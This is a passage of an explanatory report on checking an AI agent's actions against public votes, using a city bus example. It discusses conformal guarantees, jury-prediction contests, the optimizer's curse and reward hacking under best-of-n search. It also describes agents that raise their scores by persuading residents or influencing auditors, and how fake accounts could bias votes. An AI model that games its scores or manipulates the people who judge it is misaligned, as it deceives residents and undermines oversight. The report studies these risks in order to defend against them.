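
On the chatbot replies, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts. The results support the guarantee well, but the method would refer too many actions to the bus city's reviewers. At 63% coverage, 3,680 of the city's 10,000 monthly actions would need a human decision, and its reviewers can judge only 300. With a target of 80%, the cascade decided 79.1% of cases, which would still leave about 2,090. The method fixes the error rate and lets the number of referrals vary, but the city has a fixed number of reviewers. The city would need a safe default for most undecided actions, such as keeping the present timetable, and could send reviewers only those where the default might do serious harm.

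The cases the cascade left undecided are also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the ones it decided. This is evidence that the models refer the right cases, but each case will need several reviewers, so the 300 reviews will cover even fewer actions.

#### Later versions

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less strict guarantee and a different measure of confidence. Its system prompts a model with each pair of options twice, once in each order, and averages the results. Suppose the model gives the vans a 90% chance of being people's choice when they come first in the prompt and 30% when they come second. The average is 60%, so the system treats the case as uncertain, although a single prompt with the vans first would have suggested high confidence.

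Badshah and colleagues' guarantee limits the average error rate over many possible calibration sets, while Jung and colleagues' limits the error rate for at least a chosen share of individual sets. With a 10% limit and 200 cases above the threshold, Badshah and colleagues would allow 19 errors, compared with 14 for Jung and colleagues. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the system accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgements as simpler methods under the same limit. A city with a single calibration set has reason to prefer Jung and colleagues' stricter guarantee, because its error rate depends on that one set rather than on the average over many.

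*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator. On all four datasets tested, this estimator met Jung and colleagues' targets more often than simulated annotators did. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the option people would prefer. It then picks a single option only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or refers the case. A shortlist would suit the bus agent, since a panel can compare three timetables much more carefully than 100.

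#### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees concern agreement with people. If the people who judged the calibration set misunderstood a plan's consequences, a model can satisfy the guarantee by making the same mistake. *CS-WCP* (2026) develops another guarantee of this type and warns that the guarantee doesn't show that a model is unbiased, accurate or suitable for autonomous decisions.

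The guarantees also count every error equally and average over all cases. If night routes make up 20% of the actions that a model decides, an overall error rate of 15% could mean 75% on night routes and none elsewhere. Some methods give a separate guarantee for each group, as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) notes, but each group then needs its own calibration cases. A random set of 500 would include only about 100 night routes.

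Calibration cases must also resemble later ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on replies from one set of chatbots and judging replies from others, and they still met their targets in more than 90% of splits. That change was fairly mild, since the questions were of the same kind. A switch from buses to vans could change both what the actions do and what people object to. The city could add each month's random reviews to the calibration set and drop the oldest ones, but at 100 reviews a month, replacing all 500 would take five months.

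*SHIFT-JEV* concludes that shared errors limit the value of a second model, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that decision models and language models tend to fail on the same cases. If the first model confidently misjudges how nurses feel about shared vans, it won't refer the case, and a stronger model might have confirmed the mistake anyway. Random human review remains the best protection against confident errors.

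### Paying models to predict a panel

A city could also have many models compete to predict a panel's judgments. Suppose the models rate all 10,000 actions before the city draws 200 at random for the panel to judge. The city pays for each model according to its accuracy on those 200 and uses the most accurate model's ratings for the remaining 9,800. Since nobody knows in advance which actions the panel will judge, this rewards accuracy on all of them. The panel can also work slowly, because its caseload no longer grows with the number of actions.

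Ozzie Gooen calls this prediction-augmented evaluation. It resembles Hanson's markets, but the models predict a judgement instead of a measured outcome, so the city can judge a plan it never carried out. However, a model is not rewarded for being right when the panel is wrong.

How the city picks cases affects competitors' incentives. If it always sends the panel the most doubtful predictions, competitors will put their effort into the actions they expect the city to pick. If competitors can send arguments to the panel, they may point out something useful, but they can also profit by persuading the panel to agree with their predictions.

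In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen suspects that organisers can spend less on evaluators. But with few judgements, they may pick the wrong winner. Suppose one model predicts the panel correctly 75% of the time and another 70%. If their errors are independent, the worse model will score higher in about one in five contests with 100 judged cases.

#### The Deep Funding contests

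The closest real trial is Deep Funding, which divides money among open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain network. Contestants built models that predicted each project's relative importance (*Deep Funding*). Jurors scored a subset, and the models with the smallest errors on that subset set the weights for all the projects.

A later round used a prediction market to allocate $350,000. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, traders gain money by moving prices towards the evaluators' data and lose money by moving prices away from it. Gitcoin, the funding platform that hosted the round, lets an evaluator's judgement take precedence if there are signs of manipulation or prices are very volatile.

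So far, the contests have provided more evidence about jurors than about how well models predict them. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors, who said which of two projects mattered more. On 60 pairs of Ethereum's main components, two jurors agreed 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On 28 pairs from a more varied set of projects, they agreed 89% of the time. Both figures have a margin of error of more than ten points, but we would expect people to agree more when the options differ more.

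Disagreement among jurors limits how accurate any prediction can look. If jurors agree with each other 63% of the time and split in the same proportion on every pair, about 75% of them take the majority view. A model that always predicted the majority correctly would match an individual juror only about 75% of the time. The city should have several people judge each sampled case, or it will penalise good models for disagreements between reviewers.

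Jurors also exaggerated differences. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of a later voting tool for the jurors, jurors typically rated one project five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix, which would have given Solidity about a quarter of all the money. The voting interface didn't show jurors this effect, so we can't know whether that juror intended it. Reviewers of bus plans should be able to see what their ratings would make the agent do.

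The small amount of jury data also limited the models. One contestant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* reported that a model didn't generalise well and blamed the lack of data. Another entry in the thread had to estimate the value of 45 projects from 374 comparisons.

A related contest had better results. Mehta (2026), in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, reports that 11 models predicted how $1.5 million in grants would be divided among projects. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses. But the models predicted the outcome of a grant round, not the judgements of a sampled jury, and random guessing is easy to beat. Mehta helps run Deep Funding. A stronger test would draw new projects after the contest, have a jury judge them, and compare the winning model with the average of all entries.

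### How to keep reviewers useful

Deep Funding's first phase collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in roughly nine months, or about 14 per person. The developer of the new tool then made it easier to use, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin shared the announcement, but only about 20 people completed the process. *Lessons from Building Verdict* concludes that motivation was the main constraint. It proposes funding a project only if someone associated with it takes part. A city can't deny bus service to residents who decline to review timetables, so it would probably have to pay people to do it.

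Most of the best data came from sessions where an organiser sat with a participant or talked them through the task on a call. These sessions cost far more per case, which is another reason to limit the number of cases.

It is less clear how long reviewers should spend on each action. The organisers suggested anywhere from five seconds to ten minutes. Jurors typically took 2.8 minutes for Ethereum's main components and 1.3 minutes for the more varied projects, and *deepfunding jury analysis* found little evidence that more time led to better decisions. But jurors chose their own pace and may have spent longer on harder pairs, which could hide a benefit. The analysis also inferred thinking time from the gaps between votes. The finding may not apply to agents' actions either, since comparing two familiar projects is quite different from working out who a new timetable would leave stranded.

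Reviewers may also miss more mistakes in long sessions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, perhaps partly because almost everything a reviewer sees is harmless. In the earlier example, only about 5% of random cases contain a mistake. If the city mixes 100 random cases with 200 targeted ones, about 22% of the queue will contain mistakes, and reviewers who aren't told which cases are which will have more reason to stay alert. The city can also add a few cases with known answers and end a session when a reviewer starts getting them wrong.

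#### Should reviewers see the model's opinion?

Jurors especially liked the new tool's AI-written project summaries, and one called them the best part of the app. The tool also recommended an answer for each comparison. It filled in a whole table of weights for the software each project depends on, and maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven entries instead of judging about 70 from scratch.

This saves a lot of work, but the corrected table is no longer an independent check on the model. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant lists the AI-generated weights from the jurors' tool among the data for a model. If jurors leave most of those weights unchanged, such a contest partly measures how well one model predicts another model's weights.

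The effect on an error estimate can be large. Suppose reviewers see the model's rating first and move their own halfway towards it. In the earlier example, the average difference falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and the standard deviation of the differences falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The corrected average becomes 0.66 with a narrower margin of 0.021, so the interval no longer includes the correct 0.62. Reviewers of random cases should therefore rate an action before they see the model's score. For targeted cases, where the aim is to catch a mistake, seeing the model's reasoning may help reviewers more than it misleads them.

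#### Should reviewers see the action or its predicted impact?

A reviewer who sees only the predicted impact doesn't have to forecast anything, but can't notice a bad forecast or an objectionable method, such as plan D's phone tracking. A reviewer who sees only the action has to guess its effects, and may reject a good plan because the guess is wrong.

The city could show one group of reviewers only the predicted impact, and another group the action and the data behind the forecast. Suppose the model's average rating is 0.70, the first group's is 0.68, and the second group's is 0.62. The 0.02 difference between the model and the first group suggests that the model's ratings of described impacts are close to people's. The 0.06 difference between the two groups must come from something the descriptions leave out or get wrong, so the city should improve its forecasts and descriptions before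 it collects more votes.

When an action has already been taken, reviewers can also learn what happened. The customers in Liang and colleagues' study changed their opinion of the misleading chatbot only after they learned how their purchases had turned out. But knowing the result can make a sensible gamble look foolish, such as relying on vans that had a 90% chance of arriving but broke down. Reviewers could first rate the plan on what the agent knew at the time, and then rate the result. A low rating for the plan would point to a bad decision, while repeated low ratings for the results of well-rated plans would suggest that the forecasts are too optimistic.

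## What goes wrong when an agent picks the highest-scoring action?

The plans an agent picks tend to turn out worse than their scores suggest, even if the agent's scores are right on average. Every score contains some error, and a plan is more likely to score highest when the error raises its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by their estimated value.

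### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the bus agent compares new timetables that are all truly worth 0, exactly as good as the present one. Its scores are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The top score depends on how many timetables the agent compares:

| Timetables compared | Average top score | True value of the winner |
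|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0 |

Each of these averages is 0.2 times the expected maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The errors don't have to be normal or independent for the winner's score to be too high. Let s be a plan's score and v its true value, and suppose each plan's score is right on average. Call the plan with the top score a and the truly best plan b. Since a won, s(a) is at least s(b), and therefore

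E[s(a)] ≥ E[s(b)] = v(b) ≥ E[v(a)]

where E means the average over many repetitions. The winner's average score is at least as high as its average true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change which plan wins.

Errors that affect all plans equally don't have this effect, because they don't change which plan scores highest. Near-identical timetables share most of their errors, so a thousand of them may inflate the top score no more than a few dozen very different ones would.

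The effect is weaker when some plans are clearly better than others. If three options have true values spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the winning score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the option with the highest true value gets the highest score 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported the 0.54 figure in a correction to their paper, which had given 0.22.

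An inflated score does no harm if all the plans are equally good. But suppose each new timetable is truly worth −0.10, because any change confuses passengers. The highest-scoring of 1,000 would still score about 0.55, so the agent would replace the current timetable, which is worth 0, with a worse one.

An agent that compares more options therefore needs more accurate scores. To compare 1,000 timetables with no more exaggeration than it had with 10, the agent would have to cut the standard deviation of its errors from 0.2 to about 0.095. If it did this by averaging independent judgements, it would need more than four times as many judgements of each timetable.

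### Correcting the scores

The standard correction starts from a prior, which is an estimate of how good plans usually are before anyone scores them. If true values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and a score s has an error with standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the plan's value is

m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The less reliable a score is, the further the formula pulls it towards the mean. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 0.2. If one plan scores 0.60 with an error of 0.4, its score shrinks by four-fifths to 0.12. If a second plan scores 0.40 with an error of 0.1, its score shrinks by only a fifth to 0.32. The agent should choose the second plan, although its original score was lower.

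If all scores are equally prone to error, shrinking them doesn't change their order. It can still change the decision. For example, if a plan must score above 0.3 to be worth introducing, shrinking its score from 0.40 to 0.20 rules it out.

The correction assumes that the prior is right, that the agent knows how large its errors are, and that the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to a plan's true value. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. If τ were 0.6, the two plans' scores would shrink to 0.42 and 0.39, and the first plan would win again. If the second plan's error were really 0.4, its score would shrink to 0.08 and it would lose.

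A city can estimate the prior from the scores, but only if it knows the size of the errors, for example from its random reviews. If scores have a variance of 0.08 and errors account for 0.04 of it, true values account for the other 0.04, so τ is 0.2. In their work on online experiments, Mudd and four co-authors (2025) adjust the shrinkage for each experiment to make the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

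### When more search makes the choice worse

If these assumptions hold, searching more plans still leads to a better choice on average. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, half of the top score is then error. The top-scoring plan of 10 scores 0.44 on average and has a true value of 0.22, while the top-scoring plan of 1,000 scores 0.92 and has a true value of 0.46.

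Searching through more answers can also lead to a worse choice, as experiments with reward models show. These models learn to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its ratings as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used each one to pick the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of answers grew, the large model's rating of the chosen answer first rose and then fell.

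The gain R from picking the best of n answers closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α measures how much search helps at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gain is largest when d is α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at 1.00 with about 150 answers and fall to 0.66 with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

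Gao and colleagues point out that the shrinkage formula can't explain the fall, since it implies that a higher score always means a higher expected value. A few large errors could explain it. Suppose one timetable in 1,000 looks excellent only because the model has misread the depot's data. An agent that compares ten timetables has about a 1% chance of seeing one of these. An agent that compares 10,000 will almost certainly see several, and they are likely to fill the top of its list.

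#### Recent results

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much search a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, and searching harder than the data supports adds nothing. The number of candidate actions worth considering can therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. With 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600), the theoretical limit on the gain rises by only about 40%.

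Their experiments fitted this well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better. Both fitted far better than growth proportional to the amount of data or its square root. The preferences came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so the result still needs testing with people.

The most relevant experiment for the bus agent comes from robotics, because it also involved predicting each action's result and scoring the prediction. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot consider up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A second simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a formula scored the prediction by combining progress on the task with safety. They deliberately added errors to the second simulator, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres.

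| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty predictions | 75 candidates, accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Search helped on average even with faulty predictions, but it achieved only about half the possible improvement in safe completion and a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Results were much worse on some tasks. When the robot had to place a banana, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 50 raised violations from 40% to 80%. Khattar and colleagues picked such tasks to illustrate the problem, and each result comes from only ten runs.

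An unsafe action can score highest because its benefits outweigh a violation that the simulator correctly predicted, as with the phone-tracking plan in the bus city. It can also score highest because the simulator fails to predict the violation. To isolate these missed violations, Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The robot still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. No filter based on the same predictions could have caught these actions, so a city can't rely on strict limits alone if the same model predicts the impacts and checks the limits.

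### When one model does every job

The bus agent could use one language model to propose plans, predict their impacts and score them. A model that overlooks passengers without smartphones may propose vans that people book through an app, predict that everyone gets home, and score the vans on that prediction. If three checks each missed 20% of bad plans, 0.8% of bad plans would get past all three if the misses were independent, but 20% would if the checks all missed the same plans.

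In one design by Konya and colleagues, a single language model predicts the impact of its own outputs, guesses how people would vote on new items, and judges how well the impacts fit the items. They conjecture that a more capable model would do these jobs better, and that training it to do them better would also make it more capable, so oversight would improve along with the model. They know of no system that works this way, and they say the idea needs experimental testing before anyone can presume it viable.

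Some results support part of the conjecture. In Gao and colleagues' study, larger reward models chose better answers. Using a larger model to write the answers hardly changed the gap between predicted and true ratings.

However, a more capable agent can also search more, and its power to act may grow faster than its scoring accuracy. Suppose a new model cuts the standard deviation of its scoring errors from 0.2 to 0.15 but compares a million plans instead of 100. If all the plans are worth 0, the average score of the top plan rises from 0.50 to 0.73. To keep that average at 0.50, the model would have to cut the standard deviation to roughly half of the original 0.2.

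Shared blind spots may also be the slowest errors to improve. If the model never predicts that someone without a phone will be stranded, the score for the vans never drops, and training on these scores won't correct the mistake. More capable models don't make better predictions of every kind either. In Merrill and colleagues' study, they made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics.

The conjecture would be more convincing if each new version of a model, searching as widely as it could, chose plans that an independent panel rated higher than the previous version's. Rising scores from the model itself would not be evidence, because search raises those scores whether or not the plans improve.

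### Changing what people want

An agent can raise its score by finding a plan that people like more, or by getting people to like the plan it already has. Konya and colleagues list protecting people's wishes from malicious influence as an open problem. But influence can also happen without malice, especially if the agent both surveys residents and acts on their answers.

In the original bus example, the vans score 0.44 and cutting the night routes scores 0.34. Cutting the routes would score higher if the weight of getting night workers home fell from 0.5 to just under 0.43. That would happen if about 3.6% of residents switched from supporting that item to opposing it.

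Whether the agent gains from changing residents' minds depends on how the city uses the scores. If the agent scores each plan against votes that residents have already cast, changing their minds later can't raise the plan's score. But if developers train the agent on its scores over many months, using new votes each month, they would reward any habit that makes residents easier to satisfy, even if nobody intended this.

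#### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence on this kind of influence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people talked by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. In three of the experiments, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

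Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

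The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. With those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

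In the bus city, weights run from −1 to 1, so a shift of 12.9 points out of 100 would change an item's weight by about 0.26. If the agent shifted a little over a quarter of residents by this much just before a vote, cutting the night routes could come out ahead. With the later effect, the agent couldn't achieve this even by talking to everyone. The timing of a vote therefore matters a lot, although an agent that talks to residents every week might keep renewing the effect.

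The comparison probably overstates the danger in an ordinary consultation. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, and their audience had agreed to join a study in which the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A resident checking bus times might not spend that long reading. Not every change of mind is manipulation, either, since residents should be able to learn that a plan costs more than they thought.

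The city could detect the agent's influence by keeping it from discussing plans with a randomly chosen group of residents, then comparing their votes with everyone else's. To distinguish a gap of 0.07 in the night-worker item's weight from chance, the city would need about 1,000 votes from each group, far more than the usual 60 per item. If it found a gap, the city could investigate the cause and meanwhile use only the votes of residents who hadn't discussed plans with the agent.

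### Biasing the votes

People can also manipulate the votes directly. Konya and colleagues describe groups of bots or real people who work together to bias the results or add enough noise to make them useless.

Suppose 1,000 residents have voted on the night-worker item and its weight is 0.5. An organised group can then make the agent cut the night routes by adding 51 votes against the item. If only 60 residents have voted, four votes are enough.

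If participants can choose what to vote on, the group could cast those four votes from four accounts. If the platform assigns items at random, the group would need to control about 5% of all accounts to have the same effect, or about 300 fake accounts in a consultation with 6,000 genuine participants. Inviting a random sample of residents would make the attack harder still, because members of the group couldn't sign up without an invitation.

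Konya and colleagues suggest verifying that participants are real people, looking for suspiciously similar behaviour and removing the votes of those who show it. But night workers may vote alike because they have the same problem, and a union may legitimately encourage its members to take part. Removing their votes because they look coordinated would exclude the people most affected. The city should require stronger evidence before removing votes, such as one person running several accounts, and publish how many it removes and why.

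Secure records can show that nobody altered the votes after people cast them, but not that the votes were honest. Preference inference could also make fake votes more harmful, because a model that learns from them may predict similar votes for real residents who never saw the item.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | Plans with unreliable scores | The model is confidently wrong |
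| Random choice among good plans | Rare hidden flaws | Ordinary plans are often harmful |
| Separate models | Mistakes that only one model makes | The models share a blind spot |
| Frozen preference data | Rewards for changing people's wishes | Circumstances change, or the votes were already biased |
| Asking a person | Problems that no model noticed | Reviewers are overloaded or misled |

#### Penalties for uncertainty

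The simplest penalty requires an estimate of each score's error and subtracts a multiple of it from the score. For the two plans in the shrinkage example, subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.20 and 0.30, so the plan with the more reliable score again scores higher.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by measuring how unusual an answer is. They train a small network to predict part of a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtract the size of its error from the reward model's score. They tested this on reasoning problems by choosing among up to 512 answers:

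| Test | Reward model alone: best → 512 answers | With the penalty: best → 512 answers | Penalty alone: best → 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics, where the network had been trained. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer alone worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. This is a reason to be cautious about using a reward model on unfamiliar problems. The penalty also calls for caution because it favors typical answers. These are often right in mathematics, but the best new timetable may be unlike any the city has tried.

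#### Choosing at random among good plans

Quantilization means picking at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of ordinary plans instead of always taking the top one. Suppose one in 10,000 timetables by human planners has a severe hidden flaw. Compared with picking at random from all the timetables, picking from the top 1% makes any timetable at most 100 times more likely to be chosen, so the chance of picking a flawed one is at most 1%. An agent that always took the top-scoring timetable could pick a flawed one every time.

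When the scores are sound, choosing at random from the top plans lowers the average value of the chosen plan. In the earlier example, the value falls from 0.46 for the best of 1,000 plans to about 0.38 for a random choice from the top ten. The guarantee also depends on where the plans come from. If the agent writes the list itself and a tenth of its plans have a hidden flaw, the calculation no longer gives a useful limit.

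*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a related method called soft best-of-n. It can choose any candidate but is more likely to choose higher-scoring ones, and a setting determines how strongly it favours them. It lacks quantilization's fixed limit, so a candidate with a hugely inflated score can still be chosen almost every time.

Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with 75 candidates. When the simulator exaggerated the robot's movements, the better of their settings raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The improvement was smaller when the simulator misplaced objects. No single setting was best for every kind of error, so a city would have to tune the method on plans whose results it already knew.

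#### Separate models and fresh scores

A second model helps most if it uses different information, such as records of actual journeys instead of the first model's description of a plan. Simply using another language model may add little, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that models often make the same mistakes.

The agent should also score the winning plan again, with errors independent of those in the first score. Mudd and co-authors trace the bias in online experiments to using the same data both to choose a treatment and to estimate its effect. In the example with 1,000 worthless timetables, the winner's first score would average 0.65, but its second would average 0. This takes only one extra score, although it won't reveal an error that both scores share.

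#### Frozen preference data

The city can reduce the reward for persuasion by scoring all of a period's plans against votes it collected before the period began. If an agent talked residents in March out of wanting night buses, it would gain nothing until the next set of votes, and some of its influence could have faded by then.

But if the hospital moved its late shift in April, the agent would keep working from outdated preferences. An independent body could decide when the city needs new votes and collect them without the agent's involvement. If the agent chose the timing, it could call for votes just after a persuasive campaign.

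#### Asking a person

Reviewers should check some of the plans that won by a wide margin, as well as those the model is unsure about. An unusually high score may mean that the agent has found either an excellent plan or an error in the scoring. If most of 1,000 similar timetables score between −0.4 and 0.4 and one scores 1.2, a person should find out why before the city adopts it.

AI systems with the wrong objectives could also influence the people who audit them, a risk that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. Reviewers should therefore work from the timetable, the data and a short list of arguments for and against the plan, rather than from a conversation with the agent that proposed it. They should also have time to check the claims.

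## Has the whole method been built and tested?

Four systems have each tested part of the method, but none runs the whole process from public votes to an agent's action and then measures the action's effects. They can be compared by whose preferences they used, how many options they scored, how they predicted the options' effects, what people checked, and whether anyone measured real outcomes.

### The 2023 trial runs

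An appendix to the paper by Konya and colleagues describes two small trials of the scoring formula. In one, GPT-3.5 responded to questions such as whether abortion is morally acceptable and how to take LSD. It summarized the abortion debate neutrally and refused to help with taking LSD. It then predicted the impact of each response and judged how well that impact fitted a few example items. In the other trial, GPT-4 predicted an answer's impact and scored how well it fitted three items.

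Konya and colleagues present these results as a sign that existing models could do the computation, and the results support no stronger claim. The items were examples, not statements that a group had voted on. The appendix prints only one answer to each question, so there were no alternatives to choose between, and it includes no human ratings to compare with the scores. Predicting the impact of refusing to explain how to take LSD is also hardly a test, because the refusal changes so little in the world.

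### Democratic AI

In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind published a system called Democratic AI, which designed a rule for sharing money. People played an online investment game in small groups. Players often received different amounts of money, and each decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how much each player got back.

The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the rule to win as many simulated votes as possible. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and a rule designed by humans, and voted for the one they preferred. Most votes went to the AI's rule, which reduced the initial inequality and penalized players who contributed little.

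This is a stronger test than asking people to approve a description, because the voters had experienced both rules with money at stake. The human games also tested the predictions of the simulated players. In the bus city, this would be like running each of two timetables for a month before the vote.

But a game has a few fixed moves, and everyone can see the results within minutes. The success of the simulated players is little evidence that a model could predict how a hospital would respond to a new bus service. Training for a majority vote also did not directly reward the system for protecting a minority that did badly under its rule.

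### Searching for policies against AI harms

The next system resembles the scoring formula more closely, but it chooses sets of public policies instead of an agent's actions. The policies came from a study called *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). Each participant read three short stories about harms from generative AI in the news and made 12 proposals in total for who should do what to prevent them. A second group rated how much they agreed with each proposal, from 1 to 7, and how high a priority it should have, from 1 to 3.

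Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, then searched for good combinations of these proposals. They had 31 policies against political manipulation, 16 against unemployment and 26 against sensationalism. To score a set of policies, a language model (o3-mini) rewrote three stories about the harm as if the policies were law. The same model rated the severity of the harm and its magnitude, meaning how many people it affects, before and after the rewriting. The score was

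F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the fall in harm, C the cost and D public support, and α, β and γ are the weights that policymakers give them. M counts severity for 65% and magnitude for 35%. If severity falls from 4.0 to 2.5 and magnitude from 3.5 to 2.5, M is 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 1.0, or about 1.33. C adds up the cost of every policy in the set, which the four authors rated from 1 to 3. D is the average of the policies' public ratings, where each rating is priority times agreement. Software put all these measures on a common scale before weighting them.

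Because C is a sum and D is an average, the formula favours short lists. The most popular policy against manipulation, which asks technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data, has a public rating of 19.74 out of 21 and a cost of 2. People also strongly support the second most popular, which asks news publishers to disclose any use of AI, but adding it worsens two of the three terms by lowering the average rating to 19.32 and raising the cost to 3.

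#### How the search works

The 31 policies can form 2³¹ sets, or about 2.1 billion. Barnett and colleagues scored only a small fraction of these, using a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by imitating breeding. For manipulation, it starts with 201 random sets. Sets with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Four times out of five, two parents swap part of their lists, and each policy then has a 3% chance of being switched on or off. The three best sets always carry over to the next generation. The algorithm stops when new generations bring no improvement.

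The researchers also judged some policies legally or technically infeasible, and a single such judgment ruled a policy out whenever cost was considered. That left 22 policies against manipulation and about 4.2 million possible sets of them. Fifty generations of 201 sets would cover at most 0.24% of these. The algorithm may therefore miss the best set, and repeated runs often gave different answers. One run cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days, which is acceptable for a policy study but far too slow for an agent that must replace a broken-down bus.

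#### How well the model matched people's ratings

Barnett and colleagues fitted the model to laypeople's ratings by refining its prompt, without retraining the model. The final prompt asks for the verdicts of five imaginary judges, such as an investor and a concerned citizen, and the researchers used the combination of judges that best matched people's ratings.

People disagreed widely, so individual ratings were unreliable. In a first set of 234 stories, each rated by six or seven people, the reliability between raters averaged only 0.07. For the final test, 109 Americans each rated six of 18 stories, which gave about 36 ratings per story and made the averages steadier. The model's ratings correlated with these averages at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility.

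This is fairly good agreement, but it comes from only 18 stories, and the 95% confidence interval for the severity figure runs from about 0.52 to 0.92. The stories also covered three different harms, so some of the correlation may come from telling the harms apart. Judging how much a harm changes between two versions of the same story, as the search requires, is more difficult. Two Claude models gave lower ratings than o3-mini, but the changes they found between versions did not differ significantly from those o3-mini found. That makes a quirk of one model less likely, though it doesn't rule out errors that all the models share.

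#### How the weights changed the result

Barnett and colleagues ran the algorithm 14 times for each harm, with seven combinations of weights. These are the averages over the three harms:

| Weights: harm / cost / public support | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude | Policies chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 11 |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 5 |
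| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 3 |
| 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 7 |
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 2 |

The weights strongly affected the length of the list. When cost had no weight, the algorithm chose at least one infeasible policy, such as a law against using AI to misrepresent facts, in 67% of runs. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding such policies instead of treating infeasibility as a high cost.

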